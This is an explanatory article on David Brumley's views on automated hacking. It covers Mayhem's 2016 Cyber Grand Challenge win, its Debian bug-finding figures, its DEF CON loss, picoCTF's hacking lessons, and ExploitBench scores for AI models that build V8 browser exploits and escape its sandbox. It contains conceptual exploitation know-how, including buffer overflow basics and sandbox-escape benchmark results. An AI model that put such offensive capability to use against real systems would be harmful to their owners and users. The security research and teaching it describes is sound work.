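# David Brumley's public views on autonomous cybersecurity since the Cyber Grand Challenge

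## Who is David Brumley, and what did Mayhem do?

David Brumley is an American computer scientist and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He works on software security, studying how attackers break into computers through flaws in programs and how to find those flaws first. His best-known work is Mayhem, a system that searches programs for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) without human help. Mayhem proves each vulnerability by producing an exploit, an input that uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the computer. It can then write a patch, a change that removes the flaw or blocks its use. In August 2016, Mayhem won the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest for machines that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in Las Vegas. Brumley has since argued in essays, talks and interviews that computers must take over much of the work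 of securing software.

Before he became a researcher, Brumley was assistant computer security officer at Stanford University, where he responded to more than 1,000 incidents. In early 2000 he helped to trace the attackers who had knocked Yahoo offline. He earned a master's degree at Stanford in 2003 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2008, then joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty. In one early project he recovered a server's secret encryption key over a network in about two hours by measuring how long the server took to answer. In 2008 he showed that a computer can compare a patched program with the unpatched original and produce a working exploit, sometimes within seconds. His research group later generated exploits directly from binaries, the form of a program that a computer runs, without the source code that people read. The group's article *Automatic Exploit Generation* argues that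 this work helps defenders because they can fix the bugs with working exploits first.

Brumley founded the company ForAllSecure in 2012 with Thanassis Avgerinos and Alexandre Rebert, two researchers from his laboratory. By July 2016, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Professor To Compete in Computer Vs. Computer Hacking*, he was the company's chief executive, a professor, and the director of CyLab, the university's security institute. He also advised the university's student hacking team and helped to create picoCTF, a hacking contest for school students. SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon later gave ForAllSecure a $45 million contract to use Mayhem on military software. The company eventually took the name Mayhem Security. Bugcrowd, which pays outside hackers to report flaws in its customers' systems, bought it in November 2025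 and made Brumley its Chief AI and Science Officer. Brumley has been selling this kind of technology for nearly all the time he has advocated it, and many of the published figures about Mayhem come from him or his colleagues.

### A hacking contest without people

Brumley's case for machines starts with the amount of software in the world. In an essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, whose opening BINUS University reprinted, he writes that the world's software grows by 111 billion lines of code a year and that there are too few well-intentioned hackers to check it all. DARPA (2016) shared this concern, describing the work of finding and countering flaws as "still effectively artisanal". The agency had already run races for driverless cars, and for software it used the format of capture the flag (CTF), a contest in which hackers score by attacking rivals' systems and defending their own. Brumley also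 had a business reason to enter, because his company, he writes in the essay, needed a way to prove that its technology worked.

About 100 teams entered the qualifying stage in 2015, and seven reached the final. Brumley (2018) writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem's opponents included groups from Berkeley and Santa Barbara, the defense contractor Raytheon and a two-person team from the University of Idaho. First prize was $2 million. The whole challenge had a budget of $55 million, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

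Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities by itself. DARPA wrote a new, simplified operating system for the contest, closely related to Linux, so that no team could win with tools it already had. In the qualifying stage, a system only had to crash a program and supply a patch that prevented the crash. In the final, an exploit had to show control over what the program did next, which is much closer to what a real attacker needs.

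The final took place on August 4, 2016. Seven racks of computers stood on a stage, disconnected from any outside network, and a robotic arm carried discs of data across the air gap so that DARPA could compute the scores. Lunge Technology's contest archive, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours. According to fuzyll's analysis of the released data, *The Only Winning Move*, 15 sets of programs were in play in most rounds.

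Rebert, who captained the team, explained the scoring to Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, an episode of ForAllSecure's own podcast. For each program, a system earned points according to how many of its six rivals it could exploit and whether any rival had exploited it. DARPA also ran every patched program through many tests and deducted points if the patch had changed what the program did or slowed it by more than 5%.

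DARPA then gave every patch to the other teams' machines. A rival could study a patch for gaps, attack the patched program, or copy the technique and submit it as its own. Rebert thought this improved the contest, because teams could no longer rely on secrecy to protect a weak patch.

### Guessing an input and solving for one

Mayhem searched for flaws with two methods, and a very small program shows the difference between them. Suppose the program reads two 32-bit numbers, a and b, and fails only if a = 42 and b = 31337:

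```
if (a == 42)
    if (b == 31337)
        crash();
```

Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs to see which make it crash. Each of the two numbers has 2^32 possible values, so a random pair has a 1 in 2^64 chance of being right, the same odds given in a University of Washington course for a similar two-number program. At a million tries a second, finding the right pair would take more than half a million years on average.

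Symbolic execution solves for the input instead of guessing it. The tool runs the program with the symbols a and b in place of numbers. At each branch it records the condition for going each way, so when it reaches the crash it has the formula "a = 42 and b = 31337". It passes this formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. This example is easy because the formula already gives the values. In a real program, the conditions may involve arithmetic on hundreds of input bytes, and solving them can take most of the computing time.

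Symbolic execution is difficult because a program can have so many paths. *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014), which Brumley co-wrote, illustrates this with a seven-line program that reads 100 characters, counts how many are the letter B, and fails if the count is exactly 75. Each character either is or is not a B, so there are 2^100 paths, and a tool that examines them one at a time will never finish. The version of Mayhem used at the time missed the bug within a one-hour limit, as did three other tools. The paper's solution, veritesting, merges the two sides of a simple branch into a single formula instead of following each separately. The formulas become harder to solve, but there are far fewer of them. With veritesting, the system found the bug in 47 seconds.

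Fuzzing also takes far fewer than 2^64 tries if the fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code. In the two-number example, it would find a = 42 after about 2^32 tries, save that input, and then vary only b. The total is roughly 2^33 tries, or less than two and a half hours at a million tries a second. If another tool can supply an input with a = 42 at the start, the fuzzer needs only about half as many tries.

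ForAllSecure built its contest system around this kind of exchange. Its fuzzer, Murphy, and its symbolic executor shared a database of inputs that had reached new parts of a program, according to Defense One (2016). Brumley explained there that the fuzzer was "great at quickly finding shallow bugs" but failed on complex cases, while symbolic execution got deep into a program but was sometimes too slow to explore everything it reached.

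By the end of the contest, fuzzing had found 67% of the team's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. Brumley warns that these percentages record only which method finally triggered each bug. Often the symbolic executor had reached a promising stretch of code and passed it to the fuzzer, which then produced the crash. To measure what each method contributed, the team would have had to run each one alone on the same programs. Brumley concludes that a cooperating set of techniques will always beat any single one, which is plausible, but bug counts from one contest can't establish it. The conclusion was still a change of mind for a group that had built its academic reputation on symbolic execution, and he writes that looking for the best single method had been a mistake.

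### When to leave a bug alone

In ForAllSecure's *The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge With David Brumley*, Brumley says the contest required a machine to find flaws, repair them, and decide when to deploy the repairs.

Mayhem could protect a program in two ways. It could harden the whole binary with general defenses, which Brumley compares to seatbelts because they help whether or not anyone knows of a particular flaw. It could also add a safety check at the exact place where the program had crashed. As soon as a new program arrived, Mayhem began generating test inputs and recording how the program handled them. It replayed these inputs against each patched version to check that the program still worked and to measure how much slower it ran. It could then choose among several candidate patches and the original.

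Keeping the original program was often the best choice, because a patch was certain to lose points and might not save any. Installing one took the program out of service for the next round, so the team scored nothing on it. A patch that slowed the program by more than 5% also lost points in every later round. The benefit depended on whether a rival would exploit the flaw. If p is the chance of that, L is the loss from being exploited and C is the loss from patching, then patching is worthwhile only when p × L is greater than C. Rebert recalled that rivals exploited fewer than half of the programs in the final, so p was often low. He said one team patched everything and it did not work out well.

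Mayhem had to estimate p from indirect signs. If it had found a bug within two seconds of starting, its rivals would probably find the bug too, and patching was worthwhile. A report from DARPA that one of Mayhem's programs had crashed was weaker evidence, since a crash does not mean that anyone has a working exploit. The team expected some opponents to patch after every crash anyway, so when Mayhem could crash a program but not exploit it, the team had it send the crashing input to try to make a rival waste a round on repairs.

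The 5% figure applies to DARPA's scoring, not to security in general. In the contest, a team could lose only a limited number of points to a successful attack. A company that loses its customers' records has no such limit on L, so the same calculation would justify accepting a slower program far more often.

### How a stalled machine won

In his *Spectrum* essay, Brumley describes his team in the hotel ballroom during the final, "fairly sure that we had just lost". He explains why in the podcast interviews. Team members could not touch their machine, but they could see records of its network traffic, and they noticed a round in which Mayhem had sent nothing. That should have been impossible, because Mayhem always sent something to confuse its opponents, even when it had no exploit to send. It sent nothing in the next two rounds either.

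The team asked DARPA to let them reboot Mayhem. Mike Walker, who ran the contest, refused because an audit had found no fault in the hardware or in DARPA's own systems. He said the rules required full autonomy, and "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail". Meanwhile, the audience was watching a delayed replay of the early rounds, in which Mayhem was far ahead. Rebert had to go on stage and say how excited he was to be leading. His teammates gave away the T-shirts they had brought.

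Accounts differ on when the trouble began. *Mayhem is a machine that can automatically detect, exploit, and patch cybersecurity*, Polycount's summary of the *Spectrum* essay, puts it about 40 rounds in. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, Zurier's (2016) next-day report, puts it past the halfway point. The cause is also uncertain, since the team had kept few logs. Tyler, one of the engineers, thought Mayhem had fallen behind rather than crashed, because it was still working through data from earlier rounds and DARPA's system rejected answers for rounds that were already over. A failing disk may have slowed the main database. Ned, another engineer, suspected a fault that appeared only after many hours, because the team had never rehearsed a game that long. Near the end Mayhem seemed to start working again, as TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap* also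 describes. Tyler thought this was because one of its late answers happened to be for a program that was still in play.

Mayhem still won, partly because it had built up a large lead while it was working and partly because the scoring rules helped it. A machine that submits nothing installs no patches, so its programs keep their full speed and functionality, and it earns full marks for both. Few exploits were circulating, so Mayhem lost few points for the missing patches. Rebert said afterwards that being down had turned out to be "a pretty good strategy".

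This makes the victory harder to interpret. The early lead is good evidence that Mayhem could find, exploit and patch flaws faster than six strong competitors, but the points from the later rounds mainly reflect how the contest was scored. Polycount supposes that Mayhem would have finished far ahead if it had kept working, but it would also have kept losing points for patches, some of them unnecessary. Brumley notes that the final scores were not very far apart. DARPA quoted Walker calling the event a first step that was "about lighting a spark". Mayhem then played against human teams and came last.

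### Thousands of bugs in Debian

DARPA supplied the programs for the contest. Brumley cites tests on Debian, a free operating system built on Linux, as evidence that the same approach works on software in everyday use. In his 2018 article, he reports that Mayhem examined 37,391 Debian programs and found 13,875 new bugs. For 250 of them, it produced exploits that open a shell, a command line from which an attacker can run other programs. He puts the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit.

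Some of these figures are inconsistent. Brumley says that the analysis took three years of processor time, "five minutes per application", but three years divided among 37,391 programs is about 42 minutes each. The prices are also inconsistent. At 28 cents each, 13,875 bugs come to about $3,900, while 250 exploits at $21 each come to $5,250, although both should equal the total bill.

The 2014 veritesting paper, which reports an earlier and slightly smaller run, explains most of the second discrepancy.

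| | Avgerinos and colleagues, 2014 | Brumley, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 33,248 | 37,391 |
| Processor time | 18 months | 3 years |
| Distinct bugs | 11,687 | 13,875 |
| Exploits that open a shell | 152 | 250 |
| Cost per bug | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| Cost per exploit | none stated | $21 |

At 28 cents each, the 11,687 bugs of the 2014 run cost about $3,270, or roughly $21.50 for each of the 152 exploits. Both of Brumley's prices therefore seem to come from that run, and he set them beside totals from a later one. The 28 cents was an estimate of what the work would have cost on Amazon's cloud service, because the team used its own cluster of 100 virtual machines.

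Two summaries of the *Spectrum* essay misread the number 250. Polycount and AlphaAtlas, the latter in *Engineers Automate Software Exploitation and Patching*, both write that Mayhem found 14,000 vulnerabilities, of which 250 were new. In Brumley's article, all 13,875 bugs are new, and the 250 are those with a working shell exploit. The 2014 results in the earlier paper follow the same pattern, with a large number of distinct bugs, 224 in which the input overwrote the address of the program's next instruction, and 152 confirmed exploits.

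It is also a mistake to call all 14,000 of them vulnerabilities. In *1.2k bug reports for Debian, some may be security*, Rebert (2013) told Debian's developers that the team had prepared a first batch of about 1,200 reports. In a follow-up message, Rebert (2013) confirmed that most of these bugs had no security implications. Even a shell exploit may be of little use to an attacker, because many of these programs run with only the rights of the person who starts them. The attacker would first have to trick someone into opening a harmful file or typing a strange command.

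Fixing bugs was much slower than finding them. By the time of the 2014 paper, the team had reported 1,043 crashes. Debian's developers had marked none of them as impossible to reproduce and had fixed 162 bugs. The number of fixed bugs had risen to 202 by the time of Avgerinos's doctoral thesis, *Exploiting Trade-offs in Symbolic Execution for Identifying Security Bugs* (2014), but that was still less than 2% of the bugs found. The researchers wrote that they now spent most of their time finding the right developer for each bug and disclosing the dangerous ones responsibly. Mayhem did not write patches in this study, so people had to write them.

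Brumley compares the $21 exploit with the earnings of a hacker known as Loki, who won $145,000 at the 2016 Pwn2Own contest for breaking into three web browsers. That is about $48,000 per exploit, more than 2,000 times Mayhem's cost. But the $21 covers only computing time, not the ten years of academic research and three years of commercial development that Brumley (2018) says in *The Future of Cyber-Autonomy* went into the system. Loki's $145,000 is prize money, which reflects what sponsors will pay rather than what the work cost him. His targets were also much harder. He attacked the newest versions of Chrome, Edge and Safari, which large companies spend heavily to secure, while Mayhem went through every program in Debian and kept the ones that broke. Ned told Vamosi that skeptics of automation like to object that "this doesn't work on Chrome", and the Debian study does not refute that objection.

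## Does Brumley think machines will replace human hackers?

Brumley has usually answered no. He expects machines to do most of the checking, because there is far more software than people have time to examine, and people to keep supplying the new ideas. At times, though, he has called for software security that runs without people. His view of what machines should do unsupervised has changed more than his view of what they can do. The question of who must answer for the results becomes prominent only in a 2025 interview.

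### From "fully autonomous" to "human-on-the-loop"

In July 2016, shortly before the Cyber Grand Challenge, Carnegie Mellon University paraphrased Brumley as saying that automated bug-finding would add speed and scale but would not replace people, who would always hold the necessary expertise and creativity. He also wanted more experts, since the technology would be only as strong as the people developing it. After the win, he argued for scale in The Cipher Brief's *Autonomous Hacking Bots*, saying that ten people can look at ten programs. He expected bots to remove that limit.

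By January 2018, Brumley sounded more radical. "We need to move to a fully autonomous world for software security," he wrote in the abstract of a conference talk, because people attack and defend at human speed and a defense has to work at machine speed. In a more modest article based on the same talk, he concludes that human effort "alone" does not scale, and that people can teach computers "at least a little bit" of what an expert like Loki does. The abstract describes a goal, while the article describes what Mayhem could do at the time. The argument from scale also supports adding machines rather than removing people.

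Brumley's most sweeping forecast, which comes from Polycount's paraphrase of the *Spectrum* essay, is that machines alone will eventually handle the world's cybersecurity, though Mayhem works alongside human experts for now. Polycount misread the essay's Debian figures, so its paraphrase deserves less weight than Brumley's own words.

In 2020 Brumley told Wired that the Cyber Grand Challenge had shown that "fully autonomous security is possible" and that computers could do "a reasonably good job". But he presented Mayhem as a tool that helps experts get more done. Ruoyu Wang, whose team had come third in the contest, was more doubtful. He told Wired that automated tools could not work out what a program was meant to do or detect when they were stuck. He wanted them to detect when they were stuck and ask a person.

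Brumley returned to the question in a 2022 keynote on application security, *Is the Future of AppSec Human?* The abstract cites GitHub's figure of 500 developers for every security expert. It does not answer the title's question, but it describes the fully automatic approach as "proven" and raises the question of how to get the world to adopt it.

Brumley's emphasis had changed by the time Pandagle interviewed him for the technology site TechNadu in *AI Runs Fast But Humans Steer*. The interview dates from November or December 2025, because Bugcrowd had already bought his company and Pandagle asked about 2026 as the year ahead. Brumley now wanted a "human-on-the-loop", which usually means that a person watches an automated system and can step in, whereas a human in the loop approves each step. His version combines the two, because he also wants people to set the limits of what a system may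 do and approve any critical action beforehand.

His first reason was that AI agents, programs that use an AI model to take actions for someone, hallucinate and "will confidently take incorrect or harmful action". His second was that people are ultimately responsible for the outcome. More reliable agents would weaken only the first reason, since someone would still have to answer for what they do.

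Brumley also told Pandagle that Mayhem won in 2016 because it checked its own work while its rivals installed broken patches. This explanation leaves out that the scoring rules helped Mayhem while it was stalled. The stall is arguably a better argument for human supervision, since his team noticed the problem but could not restart the machine.

The technology explains part of this change. Mayhem ran every exploit before relying on it, while a language model can describe a flaw that does not exist. Brumley's commercial position also changed. In 2018 he ran a company that sold an automatic system, and by late 2025 he worked for one that sells both that system and the work of human hackers. Each view suited what his company was selling. His 2016 remarks are an exception, because he defended the need for human experts while building a machine to compete without them.

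### What people and machines are good at

The 2018 article sets out the division of labor in a short table:

| Human | Machine |
|---|---|
| Abstraction | Precision |
| Intuition | Brute force |
| Creativity | Scalability |

People can ignore detail and think about a program's general design, while a machine can track exactly what the program does at each step. A hacker can use intuition to pick out code that looks tricky enough to deserve attention, and a machine can then try an enormous number of possibilities there. Brumley therefore sees brute force as a way to get more out of a person's hunch.

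His example of creativity is the timing attack, which he had used years earlier to recover a server's key. Somebody first had to think of looking at response times. Once people have described such a class of attack, a machine can search for it in every program in the world. Until then, he writes, a machine can find only the kinds of flaw that people have programmed it to search for.

In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, Ned, the ForAllSecure engineer, told Vamosi that a crash shows something has gone wrong, but a tool flags many other signs of a bug only because a person has told it to. Brumley gave Pandagle an example of a flaw with no such sign. A shop lets a customer buy a gift and send the recipient a link. If the link ends up on social media, anyone can redeem the gift. The code does what its programmer wrote, and only someone who knows the gift was meant for one person can see the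 flaw.

### Mayhem against human teams

Brumley cites the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference, as the test. Mayhem entered it the day after its win in August 2016 and came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winners had 113,555. Vamosi gives somewhat different scores in the podcast, including 133,000 for the winners, but Brumley's table cites the conference's results page.

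PPP, the Carnegie Mellon hacking team that Brumley advised, won. Ned and his fellow engineer Tyler played for it, so Brumley had close ties to both the first and the last team. He argues that Mayhem was competitive because it led some human teams on two of the three days. Rebert was less generous. He told Vamosi that Mayhem "didn't do so well" and that the main achievement was not being last all the time.

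Some of Mayhem's trouble had little to do with hacking. DARPA was worried about leaks and did not share its contest system, so the DEF CON organizers built their own version, which was supposed to work the same way. They had little chance to test it with Mayhem. Each team received records of network traffic, which are valuable because they show rivals' attacks, but the DEF CON records had the sender and receiver swapped. Human players noticed the error and switched the labels back, but Mayhem could not interpret the records. Rebert spent much of a night correcting the problem, after which the system found a few more crashes.

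The organizers had relaxed the rules to allow this kind of help, so Mayhem was not fully autonomous at DEF CON. Tyler recalled that the Cyber Grand Challenge had around 100 programs, mostly easy to medium, while DEF CON had perhaps a dozen, all very hard. Mayhem did have an advantage, because the organizers had designed the game around the operating system from DARPA's contest, and most of the human players had to learn that system.

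Mayhem still surprised its opponents. George Hotz, known for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, was playing for PPP when he found a bug that looked very annoying to exploit. While he worked on it, Mayhem used the same bug against his team. Brumley cites a similar case as an example of precision, because the exploit depended on a program state too complicated for a person to follow. Human teams also copied Mayhem's patches. A rival team might hide a back door in a patch, hoping others would install it, but Tyler knew that Mayhem would not.

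One contest with faulty data and human repairs can't establish how far Mayhem was behind good hackers. Ned said he still did not know how it would have done on equal terms. Mayhem's score, 63% of the winner's, also overstates its skill if the DEF CON rules, like DARPA's, gave points to a machine that did nothing. The individual episodes are more informative. Mayhem beat a very good hacker to a difficult exploit, but it was defeated by two swapped labels that any person would have noticed.

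A mixed team might have combined these strengths. One team that used its own Cyber Grand Challenge machine to help its human players finished tenth. Rebert pointed out that it is hard to know whether such a team's result is due to the people or the machine.

### ExploitBench

The swapped labels support Brumley's claim that a machine handles only what someone has programmed it to handle. But Mayhem was built by hand, whereas language models learn from vast amounts of text and code without anyone giving them a list of bugs. Brumley has adjusted his claim to account for this, saying in the 2025 interview that AI is "only able to be smart about things it's been trained on". The new claim is harder to test, because a large model's training may include most of what hackers have published.

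In May 2026 Brumley and Seunghyun Lee, a Carnegie Mellon researcher who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, released a test of how well AI models can exploit known flaws. Anthropic had recently described Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, as a major advance in hacking ability. Brumley wrote for Bugcrowd that some articles called it the end of human application security and others called it hype, and that he wanted data.

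*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, a model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action, such as running a command. ExploitBench measures 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes, whereas earlier tests mostly recorded only whether a model could make the program crash.

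For three of the nine models, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each stage. Each model had three attempts at every flaw, and the best result counts.

| Tier | What the model achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 4 | Triggered the flaw, for example with a crash | 37 | 27 | 23 |
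| 3 | Gained limited control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| 2 | Gained abilities outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Ran code of its own choosing (full control) | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox, a barrier around the memory that a web page's code uses, stopped almost every model except Mythos. Few failures came from running out of turns, so Lee and Brumley think the weaker models lacked the necessary reasoning, not the time.

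A program does all the grading. It runs each submission three times with the memory rearranged and gives credit only if the submission works every time. This makes it hard to score by copying a published exploit. In the main runs, 429 submissions contained a fixed memory address, and none earned credit for it.

Other accounts say that Mythos gained full control on 21 flaws, not 18. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), gets the higher figure by combining the main runs with a second set in which the model received reminders, for instance to keep going if it stopped early. Mythos succeeded on 16 flaws in the second set. If all these figures count the same runs, it exploited five flaws only without reminders and three only with them, which looks more like luck than a benefit from the reminders. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude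 Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes the reminders as human hints, but the test software sent them automatically.

The paper reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, gained full control on one flaw, and only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. The public leaderboard and Brumley's post both give the number as two. Brumley also writes that GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on around 50% of the flaws, but in the paper's main runs it did so on two out of 41, or about 5%. With reminders, it gained limited control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, or 54%, so Brumley may have taken his figure from the wrong tier.

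Mythos's main runs cost an average of $204 each. Three runs for each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000 in total, or $1,400 for every flaw Mythos fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. The reward shows that Google considers the work difficult, though, like Loki's prize money, it doesn't measure what the work costs.

### Better than most experts, but not the best

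Brumley judged Mythos to be "not yet at the level of the very best human experts", but already better than he would expect most security researchers to be on a target like this. Lee read its transcripts and compared it to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. No people took the test, so both comparisons rest on the two men's experience.

One of Mythos's exploits bears on Brumley's claim about training. Public exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed a more reliable approach with the person who wrote one of them, but they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos carried it out, and Lee knew of no public description of the technique. Lee told The Decoder that Mythos also reproduced a different flaw that human researchers had failed to reproduce for more than a year. Lee and Brumley found that the models generally took techniques from their training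 and adapted them to each flaw, much as a human expert would. Training limits a model that can do this only in the loose sense that education limits a person.

The test has important limits, most of which Lee and Brumley acknowledge. The models did not have to find the flaws, because the patches showed them where to look, and some patches included a test that triggered the flaw. The flaws were public, so the models may have seen them discussed during training, and Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorization in every case. They also did not test whether an exploit would work outside the laboratory, on a computer whose exact software version the attacker doesn't know.

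V8 is also only one target. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark from Berkeley and several other institutions, covers 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Mythos produced working exploits for 157 of them and GPT-5.5 for 120, a much smaller gap than on ExploitBench. Those runs had some defenses switched off, and each model used tools from its own developer.

Commercial interests are also involved. Bugcrowd sells AI companies practice environments for teaching their models to hack, and Brumley's post about ExploitBench advertises those environments. Anthropic ran the ExploitBench tests on its own models and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results.

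### Newer models

Models improved quickly after May. Epoch AI explains that ExploitBench's leaderboard ranks them by the average share of the 16 capabilities they reach. Mythos Preview's best average was 9.9, or 62%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, lists 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 78.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI tested without its usual safeguards. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5.1 also does substantially better than Opus 5. A perfect score means full control on all 41 flaws, so a model reached the test's maximum after about four months.

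OpenAI was concerned that its models might have learned about the 41 flaws during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second test with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August. Astra gained full control in 39% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5.5%, or 11.5% when the limit on turns interfered less. Memorization could explain part of Astra's drop from 100%, but the second test was also harder. It required exploits to work in official releases of Chrome, and some of the 20 flaws may not allow full control.

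During that test Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In separate trials run by experts, it discovered new flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a complete attack. These results answer the main objection to ExploitBench, that the models were told where to look. They also contradict Brumley's claim if he meant that a machine can't find a flaw unless someone has described that flaw to it. But his 2018 point about creativity concerned only whole new classes of attack, such as the first timing attack, and OpenAI reports no new class.

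Brumley's ranking of Mythos below the best people is harder to apply to Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. It succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, Elite.

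## Why does he teach students to hack if machines can do it?

Brumley has taught hacking for most of the time he has worked on automating it. He argues that there are too few trained defenders, that most teenagers never learn the profession exists, and that defenders have to find flaws before criminals do. He also thinks good automation needs people who understand attacks. His best-known teaching project is picoCTF, a free online hacking contest for school students that Carnegie Mellon started in 2013. AI agents can now solve most of its puzzles, so the scores are a poor measure of what students know, but students can still learn from the puzzles.

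### A crashed robot and a flag

In the summer of 2012, researchers from the US National Security Agency (NSA) visited Carnegie Mellon and met its competitive hacking team, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP). The team offered to run a contest for high school students, and the NSA provided the initial funding. Eight PPP students built the contest over four months with five students from Team Osiris, a group of game designers at the university's Entertainment Technology Center. *picoCTF* (Chapman and Brumley, 2013) reports that the students worked 10 to 40 hours a week on top of their other commitments. Brumley led the project, and *Beating Them at Their Own Game* (Burns, 2015) also credits Peter Chapman and Jonathan Burket as creators.

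In the 2013 game, players found a crashed robot in the backyard and repaired it by solving puzzles. Each puzzle hid a flag, a short piece of text that players submitted for points. The first level required no programming experience, and solving three of its five puzzles opened the second. In later levels, players went to a spaceport to recover the robot's ship and then to a hacking contest in space, where some puzzles were as hard as those in professional contests. Of the 1,938 teams that solved at least one puzzle, 1,541 finished the first level, 930 finished the third and three finished the fourth.

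A series of puzzles from 2018 shows how the contest teaches. Owens, Fulton and colleagues, in *pico-Boo!*, describe how it introduces the buffer overflow, a classic way to take control of a program. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory, called a buffer, for what the user types. If the program doesn't check the length, any extra characters spill into the memory beyond it. That memory includes the return address, which tells the computer where to continue when the current part of the program ends. In a simplified case with room for 16 characters, a player types 20:

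```
Memory:  [ room for 16 characters ][ return address ]
Typed:   [ AAAAAAAAAAAAAAAA       ][ AAAA           ]
```

The computer then tries to continue at the address "AAAA", finds nothing it can run there, and crashes. In the first puzzle, Buffer Overflow 0, the crash makes the program print the flag, so the player only has to type too much. In the second, the player must choose the extra characters so that the address points to a part of the program that would otherwise never run. The third also requires passing that part the right inputs. The fourth adds a defense called a canary, a four-byte value that the program checks to detect an overflow. Mayhem looked for the same kind of overwritten address when it searched Debian, so students were learning to do by hand what Brumley's software did automatically.

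At first, the site closed when each contest ended. Megan Kearns, who runs the program, recalls in *CMU’s picoCTF Seeks To Make Cybersecurity Education More Accessible* (Carnegie Mellon University) that people wrote to ask for the puzzles back because they wanted to learn, not compete. The organizers reopened the 2018 and 2019 puzzles for practice. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39,349 people took part in the 2019 contest, but 115,879 had registered by the time its site closed in late 2020. CyLab then kept the whole library open all year, though its own article, *picoCTF aims to close the cybersecurity talent gap* (2025), dates the change to 2019. In 2026 the site became CyLab Security Academy.

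Brumley founded picoCTF, but other people turned it into a year-round school. Hanan Hibshi, a Carnegie Mellon teaching professor, later became a faculty adviser to the program. She told CyLab that charging for lessons would add to existing barriers, because many schools struggle to offer any computer science. She and Kearns also run a summer boot camp for teachers. In *How picoCTF is Preparing High School Educators to Teach Cybersecurity* (Johnson, 2024), Hibshi explained that many of these teachers came to computing from subjects such as math or business before someone asked them to teach security. CyLab Security Academy now lists Hibshi and CyLab's director, Lorrie Cranor, as its faculty advisers.

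### Why start with attack?

Brumley told Burns that most high school guidance counselors "don't even know it's a field", and that this motivated his work with schools. Two years later, in *Carnegie Mellon's CyLab challenges high school students to give hacking a try* (2017), he described a "tremendous shortfall" of experts and again blamed it mainly on people not knowing they could enter the profession.

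Lack of awareness would justify any introduction to computer security, but Brumley also argues specifically for teaching attack. He told Burns that students need to find vulnerabilities "before the bad guys". In the interview *5 minutes with Dr. David Brumley* (Henriquez, 2020), he advised against defense-only contests, because no football coach would train a team only to stop the other side from scoring. He said good security experts first work out what could go wrong and then how to fix it. The buffer overflow puzzles support his argument, since a canary makes little sense to someone who has never overwritten a return address.

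He also told Henriquez that hacking contests are a form of "deliberate practice", which breaks a skill into specific problems that get steadily harder. Students need to learn the theory and apply it, and the field changes so quickly that they must get used to teaching themselves. This is his best answer to why anyone should learn what a machine can do, because the organizers already know every flag and a puzzle is useful only for what the student learns by solving it.

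Brumley saw no conflict between this teaching and his research. In the same conversation with Burns, he said that students should learn to find flaws and that computers should learn to "check themselves". His 2016 remark that automation is only as strong as the people who develop it connects the two aims. Two of Mayhem's engineers, for example, also played for PPP. Chapman and Brumley planned to generate many versions of each picoCTF puzzle, partly to give students a reason to write programs that solved them.

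That connection is weaker for language models, which don't need a programmer to list each kind of flaw. But people still have to judge what the models produce. Brumley also has a business interest in a larger supply of hackers. ForAllSecure hired them as engineers, and Bugcrowd depends on them.

### "These aren't dark arts"

In 2017, in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Wanted*, Brumley answered the objection that a course in attacking computers may produce attackers. "These aren't dark arts," he said. He explained that hacking means understanding how systems are secure or insecure, and that the media often say "hacker" when they mean "criminal". He compared teaching it to teaching physics, which people can do without warning students not to build nuclear bombs. He also worried that Americans focused on crime while South Korea treated hacking as a sport, with cash prizes and television coverage.

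The physics comparison is weak, because a bomb needs rare materials and a large industrial effort, while a student who knows how to break into a webcam needs only a laptop. Brumley also told the newspaper that many of his students could break into a webcam fairly easily, and that he asks them to imagine a mother using it to watch a sick child. The contest gives students targets they can legally attack, and its rules forbid attacks on the scoring server or other teams.

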